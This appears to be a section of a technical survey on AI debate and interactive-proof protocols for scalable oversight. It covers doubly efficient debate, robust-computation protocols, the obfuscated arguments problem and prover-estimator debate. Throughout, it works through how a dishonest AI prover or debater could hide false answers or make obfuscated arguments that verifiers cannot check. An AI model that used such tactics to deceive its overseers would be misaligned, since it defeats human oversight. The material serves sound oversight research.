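Checking a few random bits would be useless in the gate protocol, because A can hide one false value among thousands. Condon and colleagues prevent this by making the debaters write their statements in an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different messages differ in a large share of their positions. At the end, the debater who argues for x adds a proof, in the format of the PCP theorem, that either a judge who decoded the debate would have accepted or the opponent encoded a statement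 badly. A false claim then leaves errors in so many places that a random check has a good chance of finding one.

This makes the debate much longer. Drucker notes that in the earlier constructions each debater had to restate roughly all previous moves at every turn, which alone makes the length grow quadratically. He uses codes designed for two-way conversations, which let both sides recover what was said even if an adversary changes some of the messages. If the original judge has a circuit of size s, the length of Drucker's debates is s up to logarithmic factors.

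Condon and colleagues do not count the bits of x, so their constant number of bits is consistent with the lower bound of log n − 3 for randomized verifiers. Their verifier could decide the parity of 1,024 bits by reading the whole input and ignoring the debate, which would count as 1,024 bits under DQC. It also needs about as many coin tosses to choose a position as B needs bits to name a gate. B's help replaces the coin tosses, and because B can locate the error, the debaters do not need to spread it out with a code.

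These methods can fail when the verifier also depends on an oracle. Russell and Sundaram consider a verifier that reads at most n^k bits of the debate, for a fixed k. Relative to a randomly chosen oracle, there is almost certainly an NP problem that no such verifier can decide. Their example is the problem of deciding whether a hidden set contains any string of length n^(2k). A debater can name such a string, but the verifier would have to read all of it to query the oracle. Doubly efficient debate avoids this limit because its verifier can read more when the oracle queries are longer.

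A verifier can also be weak because it has little memory. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) studies a verifier that reads the debate in order but can remember only a fixed number of bits, however long the input. It also tosses only a fixed number of coins, which the debaters do not see. The debaters simulate a machine with several reading heads on the input. At each step, one debater reports what every head reads. The verifier cannot follow all the heads, so it secretly picks one and checks the reports about it.

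If x is not in L, that debater has to lie about some head in every round. The opponent then concedes the round, and the verifier rejects the claim if it was following that head. Otherwise a new round begins with a new secret choice. Without the option to concede, an undetected lie could leave the verifier in a simulation that never ends. By Gezer's formula, 35 rounds reduce the error to below 1% for a machine with four heads and require 70 coin tosses. The method works for every problem in P.

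The table compares these judges with the oracle verifier. Only the oracle verifier's model requires the honest debaters to work in polynomial time.

| Judge | What it reads | What it knows | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-input judge | All of the input and the debate | What a polynomial-time algorithm can work out from them | PSPACE |
| Whole-input judge with cross-examination | The input, the debate and answers from independent copies of the debaters | The same | NEXP |
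| Busy voter | The input and a constant number of debate bits | The input and about log n coin tosses | PSPACE |
| Verifier with constant memory | The input, with one head, and the debate once, in order | A fixed number of remembered bits and coin tosses | Every problem in P |
| Verifier limited to O(log n) bits | O(log n) bits of the input and the debate | A fixed procedure for each input length | PSPACE/poly |
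| Oracle verifier, fixed answers | About l log T bits | The rules of M and at most one human answer per debate | What M decides in polynomial time with O, and NP relative to O if A supplies a witness |

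## Why the oracle calls for a second prover

If a computation uses no oracle, a single untrusted prover can do as much as two debaters. Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that interactive proofs with one prover and a polynomial-time verifier can decide. Ordinary debate also decides exactly the problems in PSPACE, but a single-prover proof doesn't have to assume that one of two debaters is honest. When the computation depends on an oracle, however, IP = PSPACE can fail, while the corresponding result for debate still holds.

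In complexity theory, a result relativizes if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. The halving protocol relativizes because A and B never look inside a step. They narrow the dispute to one step, and if that step is a query, V sends it to O. Chen and colleagues note that Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result for debate also relativizes.

### Why the single-prover proof fails

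Shamir's proof translates logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These expressions match the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at numbers such as 37, which have no meaning in logic. The verifier uses those extra values to catch lies.

Suppose a prover claims that "x or y" is true for all four combinations of x and y, when it is true for only three. The verifier could check four combinations itself, but not every combination of 300 variables. So it asks the prover for a formula g(x) that adds up the results for y = 0 and y = 1. The correct formula is g(x) = x + 1, which gives 1 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, for a total of 3. A lying prover needs a total of 4, so it might send 2x + 1. The verifier picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 37, and does all arithmetic modulo 101. The false formula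 gives 75 and the correct one gives 38. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the lie goes undetected with probability at most 1/101.

With more variables, the verifier doesn't know that the correct value is 38. It makes the prover defend the value 75 by the same method for each remaining variable in turn. At the end every variable has a random value, and the verifier has to evaluate the arithmetic version of the formula once.

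The verifier cannot evaluate the formula at values other than 0 and 1 if the formula contains a query to O, the human-judgment oracle. A rater can judge an abstract encoded in zeros and ones, but not one whose first bit is 37. The PCP theorem has a similar weakness, because its encoding of a witness depends on the exact conditions that the witness must satisfy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the best known single-prover protocol for computations with limited memory doesn't work with a black-box oracle either, because it relies on the PCP theorem.

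Two results from 1994 show that the theorems themselves are false relative to some oracles, so a different proof would not avoid the problem. Chang and colleagues considered a random oracle, which answers each new question with an independent coin flip and repeats that answer whenever the question is asked again. With probability 1, some problem in PSPACE relative to this oracle has no single-prover proof. Fortnow constructed an oracle relative to which the PCP theorem is false. With this oracle, no single power of n bounds the number of proof bits a verifier must read across all problems in NP, as recounted in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024).

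### A lie about one answer in a thousand

Suppose M asks O about 1,000 abstracts and outputs 1 if the number of yes answers is odd. A single prover claims the number is odd, and the verifier can ask raters about only 100 of the abstracts.

Suppose two populations of raters agree on every abstract except number 612, to which the first says yes and the second says no. If the number of yes answers is odd in the first population, it is even in the second. A dishonest prover facing the second population can send the same messages an honest prover would send facing the first, so the verifier can notice the difference only by asking about abstract 612. If the populations differ on a randomly chosen abstract, the verifier asks about that abstract one time in ten. A verifier that always accepts true claims will therefore accept the false one 90% of the time.

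The verifier would have to ask about at least 667 abstracts to bring this error down to one third. Longer messages, more rounds and a faster verifier make no difference, because none of them helps the verifier determine which population it is dealing with.

Barbara and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general theorem about succinct arguments, which are single-prover protocols in which the verifier does much less work than the original computation. These protocols only have to be sound against provers with limited computing power. For any time limit t, they describe a problem that a machine can solve in about t steps with a random oracle, but the verifier's number of oracle queries cannot grow more slowly than t in any succinct argument for that problem. The input in their example includes a string y, and each bit of y has to equal the parity of a separate block of oracle answers,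 so changing any one answer makes one bit of y wrong.

The result holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages. Limiting the liar's computing power doesn't help, because the liar needs at most t extra queries to work out y and then only has to run the honest prover's program with one answer reversed. A second theorem shows that, for problems with a witness, the prover's messages cannot total much less than t bits, even if the verifier may ask far more than t questions.

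The same reasoning explains why IP = PSPACE fails relative to the oracle O. A machine with little memory can find the parity of O's answers to all 2^l questions of length l by asking them one at a time. A polynomial-time verifier can ask only a tiny share of these questions, so it will almost certainly miss a single lie. Two debaters can halve the list of questions l times, leaving the verifier only one to ask.

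### What the pointer from B adds

In the debate about 1,000 abstracts, B names the false answer and V checks it. The trick with two populations no longer works, because an honest B knows which population is real. If A pretends to face the first population, B will name abstract 612, and a rater will answer no.

B's pointer is only 10 bits long, and V doesn't have to trust it, yet it saves V from checking hundreds of other answers.

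A second prover that cooperated with the first would not help here, because both could pretend to face the wrong population. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in 1991 that, without an oracle, a verifier who questions two cooperating provers separately can decide every problem in NEXP, even if the provers agreed on their lies beforehand. But this theorem also fails relative to a random oracle. Competition between provers is not always enough either if the protocol relies on the internal details of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a 1997 protocol by Feige and Kilian in which two provers compete, but it uses algebra that does not relativize.

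### When a safety result has to relativize

In a passage that Chen and colleagues quote, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute claims that an interactive-proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because people resemble oracles. A developer can ask a rater a question but has no circuit for the rater's judgment, so the developer cannot translate that judgment into arithmetic as Shamir's proof requires.

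This is a good rule when people have to judge the steps of a task, but it doesn't cover some useful results. Checking a mathematical proof in Lean or the statistical analysis in the caffeine review doesn't require a rater. Chen and colleagues cite Amit and colleagues' work on "self-proving" models, which learn to prove their answers to a verifier when the underlying computation already has an interactive proof. If a reward model replaces the raters and the developer has its weights, its rating is also an ordinary computation. A single prover could then show that the reward model rates an output as good, but not that people would.

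The impossibility theorem also doesn't rule out every single-prover protocol that relies on human judgment. The theorem uses a random oracle, whose answers have no pattern, so knowing 999 of them gives no information about the next. People's answers do have patterns, which a single-prover protocol might be able to exploit. A single-prover protocol might also be possible for tasks that are less sensitive than parity.

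Chen and colleagues pursued these possibilities in work presented at ICML in 2026. They give single-prover protocols for when M's output doesn't depend on a few of O's answers and for when O is a low-degree polynomial.

### Robust computation

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if, for every input, its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The parity of 1,000 answers isn't robust at all. But if M tests whether at least 500 answers are yes, and 600 are, then 101 answers would have to change to reverse the result.

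The definition has to allow for questions that depend on earlier answers. In the caffeine review, changing one answer may remove a study, and with it every later question about that study. Only the deliberate change counts toward ε. After it, the computation continues with O's true answers to whatever questions now arise, until the next deliberate change.

Robustness makes random checks useful. If M is 1%-robust, a prover can defend a false output only by falsifying more than 1% of the answers. If exactly 1% are false, the probability that k random checks all miss them is 0.99^k, which first falls below 1% at k = 459.

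| Share of false answers | Random checks for a 99% chance of finding one | Checks in a debate if B is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 1 |
| 1% | 459 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 1 |

At two minutes per question, 459 checks take a rater about 15 hours. The number is the same for a million abstracts as for ten thousand. (For only 1,000 abstracts, 368 checks are enough if V never picks the same one twice.)

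A prover could get past random checks in two ways. It might wait to see which answers V will check before deciding where to lie, or it might give true answers to queries that M never made. Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol prevents both.

1. The prover runs M, lists every question and answer, and sends V a short fingerprint of the list. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a program that compresses data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two lists with the same result.
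2. The prover shows that it has a list with this fingerprint, and that M asks exactly the listed questions and outputs 1 when it receives the listed answers.
3. V picks 2/ε random entries. The prover reveals them, along with evidence that they belong to the list, and V puts each question to O.

The second step uses a protocol that Kilian published in 1992. It works here because the claim no longer involves the oracle. The answers are data on a list, whether they are true or false, and O is needed only at the third step. For ε = 1%, V asks 200 questions, and the probability that they all miss the false answers is about 13%. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 1/2, which V can reduce by asking more questions.

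This protocol has computational soundness, meaning it is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time. A prover with enough power to find two lists with the same fingerprint could cheat. Chen and colleagues also give two protocols with statistical soundness, which holds however much computing power the prover has. Both use an interactive proof of proximity, in which V reads a few entries of a long list and very probably rejects the list unless it is close to one that would make M output 1. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the prover can then use a classical protocol to show that the questions V saw come from the input.

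If later questions do depend on earlier answers, the prover has to work backward. Suppose M's first questions are about which studies are relevant, and its next questions are about the methods of the relevant ones. V starts with a few questions about methods. The prover must show that these follow from the first set of answers, and then that the first set of questions follows from the input. But many lists differ only slightly from the true one, and the prover could switch between them to suit V's choices. Chen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the prover to send a checksum for each stage at the start, long enough that at most one of the nearby lists can match it.

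The statistical protocols also require more computing time from V, part of which grows with ε times the number of oracle queries in the full run. A high ε therefore requires fewer human answers but more computation, which will usually be worthwhile.

### Which tasks are robust

The contract is the first example in Chen and colleagues' paper, but their protocols for robust computation don't cover the clause-by-clause check described earlier. If all 2,000 clauses must pass, one false yes can hide the only bad clause. The misplaced commas that Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention are errors of this kind.

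Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as majority votes, could make many tasks robust. Repeating every question protects M against scattered mistakes, but it doesn't help with the lease, because a dishonest prover can put all its lies in one clause. Suppose M asks 25 raters about every clause, for a total of 50,000 answers. A prover that wants to hide one bad clause has to falsify at most 13 of them, or 0.026%. V would need about 17,700 random checks for a 99% chance of finding one, far more than the 2,000 answers in the original review.

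Votes with a clear margin are robust, but V can settle those by sampling alone. Tasks in which earlier answers determine later questions need a prover more, but they often contain a few decisions that affect everything afterward. If the first question to O in the plan for the caffeine review is whether to include studies of energy drinks, that answer could change the set of studies and the conclusion. The task is robust only if no small group of answers has that much influence. An average effect over hundreds of studies of similar size might be robust, as long as the search doesn't depend on one or two judgments.

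The formal definition is stricter still, because it requires robustness for every input. Even a vote on 1,000 abstracts fails it if some possible set of abstracts would produce a tie or a majority of one. The soundness proofs need robustness only for the input in question, and only when the true output is 0.

V can still be fooled when the count is close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 400 and the true number of yes answers is 399. A prover can reach the threshold by changing one answer, and 200 random checks will miss the change 80% of the time, so V will probably accept a false claim. The prover-estimator protocol depends on a similar stability assumption, but Buhl and colleagues say it returns no answer when that assumption fails.

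The remedy is simple for votes. V can require the prover to show at least 410 yes answers before it accepts that there are at least 400. If the true number is 399 or less, the prover then has to falsify at least 11 answers, which is more than 1%. V will reject true claims when there are between 400 and 409 yes answers, but it no longer runs a high risk of accepting a false one. It is much harder to say what margin would be safe for instructions in ordinary language.

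### Low-degree oracles

The other protocol works for any polynomial-time M, even one that computes a parity, but requires O to be a polynomial of low degree. A polynomial's degree is its highest power, so x³ + 2x has degree 3. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if two low-degree polynomials differ at one point, they differ almost everywhere.

The prover writes M's questions as a polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question and G(2) the second. It writes the answers as a polynomial F, where F(z) should equal O(G(z)) for every z. It commits to both polynomials, much as it committed to the list in the earlier protocol, and shows that M outputs 1 given these questions and answers. V then picks a random number u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and queries O once to check that O(G(u)) equals F(u).

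One false answer makes F the wrong polynomial, so F will almost certainly fail this check. Suppose M makes a million queries and O has degree 1,000. The false F can then agree with the correct one at no more than a billion points. If V chooses from 2¹²⁸ numbers, the false answer goes undetected with probability below 10⁻²⁹.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which relies on reversing one answer and leaving the others unchanged. Barbara and colleagues note that nobody can do that to a low-degree polynomial, and that others had already built succinct arguments for such oracles. Those arguments and Chen and colleagues' protocol are only computationally sound. Barbara and colleagues leave open whether statistical soundness is possible.

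Human raters pose a difficulty because G(u) is almost never one of M's questions. It is an arithmetic mixture of all of them. Chen and colleagues explicitly allow the parties to query O at such points. O must answer with the exact value of the polynomial, which a database can do if a program computes the extra values, but a human rater would receive gibberish.

Human judgment fails here because evaluating its polynomial takes too many human answers, not because the degree is too high. Any yes-or-no function of l bits extends to a polynomial with one variable per bit and a degree of at most l. For example, if the answer to 0 is yes and the answer to 1 is no, the polynomial is 1 − z, and its value at z = 5 is −4. Finding a value at a new point generally requires O's answers to all 2^l ordinary questions. A database with 20-bit addresses has about a million entries, which a computer can process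 quickly. The 2,400-bit questions about the lease would require more than 10⁷²⁰ human answers.

(The formal definition in the paper also needs a repair. It turns each question into a single number and uses a polynomial in one variable. A polynomial of degree d that isn't constant can equal 0 at most d times and 1 at most d times, so it can answer only 2d questions with yes or no. Read literally, the definition covers only oracles that give the same answer to every question once the questions are long enough. Using one variable per bit, as the paper does in its database example, avoids this.)

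Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. If such a model predicted raters perfectly, V could evaluate its formula at any point. But someone would first have to show that the model matches the raters, and V would be querying the model instead of a person.

### One honest debater or a robust task

The table compares the query counts and types of soundness of Chen and colleagues' four protocols with those of the deterministic cross-examination debate. The statistical protocols have error at most 2^−σ, d is the number of stages at which M makes queries, and Õ omits logarithmic factors.

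| Protocol | Can questions depend on earlier answers? | Oracle queries by V | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, one stage | No | O(σ/ε) | Statistical |
| Robust computation, d stages | Yes | Õ(σd/ε) | Statistical |
| Robust computation with a hash function | Yes | O(1/ε) | Computational |
| Low-degree oracle | Yes | 1 | Computational |
| Debate | Yes | At most 1 | Against any A, if B is honest |

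Doubly efficient debate puts no limit on the dishonest side's computing power, so Chen and colleagues' objection that debate needs two equally able models is weak here. Two of the four single-prover protocols do need such a limit, because a prover that could break their cryptography could cheat undetected.

The objection that debate needs an honest debater is stronger. Under the conditions of the single-prover protocols, V can catch a lie on its own. For human judgment, the relevant condition is robustness, because raters cannot answer the queries that the low-degree protocol requires. The choice is therefore between trusting one debater to point out the error and paying raters for hundreds of answers on a task whose outcome a few errors cannot change.

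A developer could use both methods when a task is robust enough. For example, V could ask B's question in every training debate and also run a single-prover protocol with 459 random checks in one debate out of every hundred. V would choose that debate after A has committed to its answers. This would require about 5.6 human answers per debate on average. If the debaters had learned to cooperate in hiding large numbers of false answers, the random checks would very probably expose them. The checks would still miss a single false clause in a lease, so V depends on B to point it out.

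Chen and colleagues leave to future experiments which realistic oversight tasks are robust and whether their protocols can run efficiently in practice. They also raise a problem that a second prover doesn't solve. Their verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it, but developers may want to train AI systems on tasks that nobody knows how to describe step by step.

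## What the debaters must know and be able to write down

Even when somebody has described the task step by step, an honest debater in doubly efficient debate must still predict how raters would answer every query M makes, and be able to write out M's whole run in steps that people could check.

### One wrong prediction

Suppose raters would say yes to 450 of the 1,000 caffeine abstracts, so A is right that at least 400 are relevant. A predicts every answer correctly except the one for abstract 87. B names that entry, V asks a rater about it, the rater contradicts A, and V declares B the winner. A loses even though the mistake changed the count by only one and could not have changed the output, because V checks only the entry that B named.

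If A predicts each answer correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 1,000 right with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A dishonest B that knows the raters perfectly would then beat an honest A in about 63% of debates about true claims, but completeness requires A to win more than half. To win 99% of them, A could make errors in only about one in 100,000 predictions.

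B's own errors can also keep it from identifying a lie. Suppose A's transcript contains a single false answer and B is 99.9% accurate. On average, B will also disagree with about one of A's true answers, and it can name only one entry. If it picks at random among the entries it disagrees with, it finds the lie about 63% of the time, or only about 10% of the time with 10,000 abstracts. B can do better if it knows which of its predictions are doubtful. The stochastic protocol tolerates only very small errors in A's stated probabilities.

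Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may attribute too much power to AI systems by assuming very accurate predictions on any question. They leave open whether the accuracy requirement can be relaxed, for example by giving the provers an approximately correct oracle O′. It can be relaxed for a simple vote. If A reports 450 yes answers, V could reject the claim only if B names 51 false ones, which would take up to 51 human answers to check. This doesn't work when one early answer determines which questions come later.

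### Steps that people can check

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that a full human-checkable transcript for a large change to a program would require the model that wrote the code to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) gives an argument that such a transcript always exists, based on the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and whatever an AI system does are both computations, so the human-checkable version of the AI's work should be at most polynomially longer than the AI's own version.

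But Brown-Cohen also explains why this may not help much. The polynomial could be n¹⁰⁰, in which case ten steps for the AI would become 10¹⁰⁰ steps for people. A model may have learned a quick shortcut from its training data, while the checkable justification is as long as the data. For example, it might translate an unusual phrase correctly because it has seen thousands of similar ones, and the full argument for the translation might have to go through them all.

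The thesis also doesn't guarantee the right kind of transcript. A developer could write out a language model's calculation as a long list of multiplications and additions, and people could check each one. This would prove that the model outputs "the clause is valid", but not that the clause is valid. For that, the steps have to be reasons that people accept.

### Questions that only the debaters can answer

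To allow for learned shortcuts, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds a second oracle, D, which represents what the debaters know. It also renames the human-judgment oracle from O to H, which is unrelated to the judge H in the 2018 model. Each oracle can answer 1, 0 or ⊥ ("I don't know"). D can answer every question that H can, and some others.

The model includes the assumption that a program, M_sim, can work out D's answer to any question z by putting simpler questions to H. This takes about c(|z|) steps, where |z| is the length of z. The function c therefore gives the approximate number of steps needed to break one of the debaters' judgments into parts that people can check. For example, A may see at once that a study's statistical method doesn't suit its data. Raters cannot see this, but they might be able to answer 1,000 small questions about sample sizes and formulas that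 lead to the same conclusion.

Suppose M runs for t steps with D's help, its questions have length t, and c(t) = t. Expanding all of D's answers would produce a transcript of about t² steps, but a recursive debate expands only one answer.

1. A writes out M's run, including D's answers, in t steps.
2. B names an entry that is supposedly wrong.
3. If the entry is D's answer to a question z, A writes out M_sim's run on z in another t steps.
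4. B names a wrong entry in this second run.
5. V checks that entry with at most one query to H.

A has written 2t steps, which is 2,000 instead of a million if t is 1,000. To ask many long questions in t steps, M must be able to change a few bits of the previous question instead of writing each one from scratch. The debate can also have more levels, with a series of oracles. Each oracle's answers expand into questions for a simpler one, and H is at the bottom. With k levels, A writes about kt steps instead of t^k, so for t = 1,000, ten levels would take about 10,000 steps instead of 10³⁰.

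### A flaw that nobody can find

The recursive debate works only if B can find the false entry. In the original protocol, B can find it by running M. But D may return ⊥ for every question in the new transcript, and A can still write 0 or 1 for each. If exactly one of these made-up answers is wrong and neither debater knows which, B has to check all of them, which brings the total back to t² steps.

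For example, let x be the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into 1,000 ranges, and says that none of them contains a divisor of x. The fast Miller-Rabin test shows that x is not prime, so both debaters know that A's answer is false for at least one range. But neither can feasibly factor a number this large, so neither can tell which range it is. At most two of the 1,000 answers are false, so a random guess by B succeeds at most 0.2% of the time. If A keeps dividing the chosen range into 1,000 smaller ones, B has to guess correctly in about 200 successive rounds.

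Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). It arose unplanned in experiments where people played the debaters. Buhl and colleagues list a solution among the things their safety argument for debate still needs.

A can cause this problem because it chooses how to divide the question. If the rules required M to be the Miller-Rabin test, B could run the test, find the first false entry and win. A developer who knows a good method can require it, but for many tasks nobody knows one, so A has to be free to propose its own argument.

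It isn't clear how common such arguments are. One commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that weak forms are frequent. If the task is to find the best of something, A may know that more work would turn up a better answer without knowing what that answer is. In most such cases, B can win if it gets more computing time. Factoring is harder because there is no useful intermediate result between having no factor and having one.

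### Planting a question with a known answer

Brown-Cohen proposed letting B test whether A can answer the kind of question it claims to answer. In the factoring example, B multiplies two primes it chose and gives the product to a copy of A that hasn't seen the debate. If this copy says that a range has no divisor when B knows it has one, B can continue the debate on that question and win. If the copy answers ⊥, B has to dispute an entry in the original transcript.

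For this, B must be able to create questions with a trapdoor, hidden information that makes them easy for B even though D cannot answer them. A must also be unable to tell these planted questions from the real ones. Otherwise, A can answer ⊥ to the planted ones and keep making up answers to the real ones.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a counterexample to the first requirement. It uses a cryptographic hash function h that turns 2n bits into n bits. The problem is to find, for a given x, a string w that makes h(x, w) equal a fixed value, such as all zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w with one calculation, but finding one takes a huge amount of trial and error. B cannot plant a solution, because finding any suitable pair of x and w is just as hard.

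Planting becomes easy if we change the problem slightly, giving both x and y and asking for a w with h(x, w) = y. B can choose x and w at random, calculate y, and keep w secret. Nobody can feasibly distinguish this x and y from a random pair. Planting works because B can choose the output y. It is hard to see what would play the role of y in a question about a contract or a scientific study.

Brown-Cohen also considers requiring that each kind of problem come up about as often as its opposite. B could then choose a random w, see whether w passes the check, and pose whichever version w solves. But the opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. A computer can quickly find a short path between two points in a network, but finding a path longer than a given length that never visits the same point twice is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method for it. Debaters should not have to solve such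 problems, so Brown-Cohen rejects the requirement.

A reader raised the simpler objection that A can answer ⊥ to every planted question. For this to count against A, B would have to show that the planted questions are about as hard as the real ones. The research team conceded in reply that they did not know how to formalize this or make the protocol work, and said they had a better protocol.

### Probabilities instead of accusations

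In prover-estimator debate, A, the prover, still divides a claim into subclaims, but B, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. A then has to say where B's probabilities are wrong and in which direction. B doesn't have to find the flaw, because if nobody can locate it, A cannot reliably identify errors in B's probabilities, and B wins.

The protocol covers questions whose correct answer, yes or no, has a proof that M can check in polynomial time with O's help, but A never writes out the whole proof. A second machine, M_D, calculates the answer to a claim from the answers to its q subclaims. After d levels of division, each remaining question concerns only a few bits of the proof and is simple enough for O to answer. The tree has up to q^d of these final questions, and a debate follows one path to one of them.

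The debate begins with A answering yes or no and B giving a probability that the answer is yes. V randomly draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and A earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then goes as follows.

1. A says whether B's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into q subclaims.
2. B gives a probability for each of the 2^q possible patterns of answers to the subclaims.
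3. V draws a pattern according to these probabilities, and M_D calculates whether it makes the current claim true (1) or false (0).
4. If A said "too low", it earns this result minus B's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse, and if it said "about right", nothing.
5. A picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

The debate is zero-sum between A and B. In the last round, a rater's answer replaces M_D's result, so each debate uses one human answer. The rater judges a few bits of the proof, which A has to supply without seeing the rest of the debate.

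Suppose A gives an obfuscated argument for a false claim. The claim depends on ten subclaims all being true, but one is false and nobody knows which. B assigns probability 0 to the claim and 1/10 to each of the ten patterns with exactly one false subclaim. These probabilities are consistent because every pattern makes the claim false, and they give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If A then picks a subclaim at random and says "too low", and the next round settles whether that subclaim is true, A gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, so on average it earns nothing.

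### Stable arguments

Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true and A is honest. B can give the same probabilities, so its estimate for the main claim is completely wrong, but its estimate for each subclaim is off by only 0.1. If B does this again at the next level, its estimates there are off by 0.01. After six levels the error is one in a million, and A gains almost nothing from a rater's answer.

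The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small errors stay small. M_D is ρ-stable at a claim if, for every ε, its result is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may depend on one another in any way. If B's estimate for a stable claim is off by ε, B can stay consistent only if its estimate for at least one subclaim is off by ε/ρ or more. A picks that subclaim. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so the amount at stake for B doesn't shrink. Over the whole debate, B loses at least ρ times as much as it gained from a false opening estimate.

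The condition always holds with ρ = q, because a wrong result requires at least one wrong answer. The important quantity is therefore how far ρ is below q. The table shows three kinds of argument, each with three subclaims per claim and ten levels, which makes 59,049 final questions.

| What makes each claim true | Actual answers | ρ | ρ¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three subclaims | All true | 3 | 59,049 |
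| At least two of the three | Two true, one false | 2 | 1,024 |
| At least two of the three | All true | 1.5 | 58 |

In the last row, two subclaims must be wrong together to reverse the result. If B wants the claim to be false 30% of the time, it can give each of the three pairs a 10% chance of being wrong. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so it is wrong 20% of the time, and the claim is false 1.5 times as often as any one subclaim.

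Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug with many studies, two thirds of which find that it works. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be flawed to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. They expect ρ to be small wherever people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science or legal arguments.

The definition of stability has changed since 2025. The first version of the paper used the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, and its main theorem contained an error, which three new coauthors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and corrected. The July 2026 version instead limits the overall probability that each answer is wrong. The new ρ is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a known measure of how easily a function's output can change, which Li and colleagues also study.

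### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.1 in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has two parts. The completeness part assumes that A can answer every subclaim in its tree correctly and that the tree is ρ-stable. An honest A then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful B is. The soundness part says that for every strategy of A there is a B that limits A's average payoff to

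P[A's answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η.

This B is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²), where n is the length of the question and each gate may consult A. Soundness doesn't require stability, so A can't win undeservedly with an unstable argument as long as B plays well, though the instability can make A lose a debate it should have won.

Theorem 6.2 applies this to training. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, A chooses its best strategy knowing that B will respond as well as possible. A's answers are then correct with probability above 1 − 5ε if η is set to ε/ρ^(d+1) and each of the two conditions on A's arguments fails for at most that share of questions.

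With the most stable argument in the table, an honest A earns at least 1/87 per debate. Guaranteeing correct answers more than 95% of the time requires ε = 0.01, so each condition may fail for only about one question in 8,650. The formula for B's size then gives about 10¹³ gates, even without the factor n and the unspecified constant. The whole tree has only 59,049 final questions, so writing it all out would take far less computation.

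B's size compares better with the tree's as the tree grows, but only for very stable arguments. B's size grows roughly with ρ^(2d), while the tree grows with q^d, so the bound guarantees savings only if ρ² is less than q. Only the last row of the table meets this condition. The number of subclaims also has to stay small, because B must give a probability for every pattern of answers. With 20 subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10¹⁸. These sizes are upper limits from a proof, and a trained B might be much smaller.

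The proof shows that a suitable B of limited size exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. It uses a procedure that starts by giving all patterns equal probability. Each step finds a test that A could use to tell B's probabilities from the truth, then adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left. But each adjustment uses the true answers, and computing them could take exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody can run this procedure.

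They estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal. For the last row of the table, that is about 58 debates, each needing one human answer. An ordinary recursive debate where B guesses at random would need about 59,000. The estimate of 58 may be too low, because payoffs can vary a lot from one debate to the next. If they do, telling an average payoff of 1/87 from zero takes closer to 87² debates, or about 7,500.

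The protocol also keeps the strict requirement that an honest A know the correct answer to every subclaim that could come up, though B may be uncertain about them. B has to know what A knows, because the proof lets B's circuit consult A at every gate. When asked in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B doesn't, Irving replied that the protocol requires the two to be similar models, and that a much stronger or very different A could make arguments that B cannot handle.

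### Proofs and contracts are left out

Barnes, who had described the original problem, praised the mathematics but argued that it should not much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she pointed out that stability rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof where every step has to be correct. She had originally asked how to tell an honest argument of this kind from a dishonest one, but prover-estimator debate rejects both.

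The objection is serious because the excluded arguments include some of the most important tasks for debate. One example is a lease in which all 2,000 clauses must be right. Doubly efficient debate can handle the lease only because A writes out an answer for every clause. Prover-estimator debate is meant for tasks where A cannot write everything out, but it works well only if no single part of the argument is essential.

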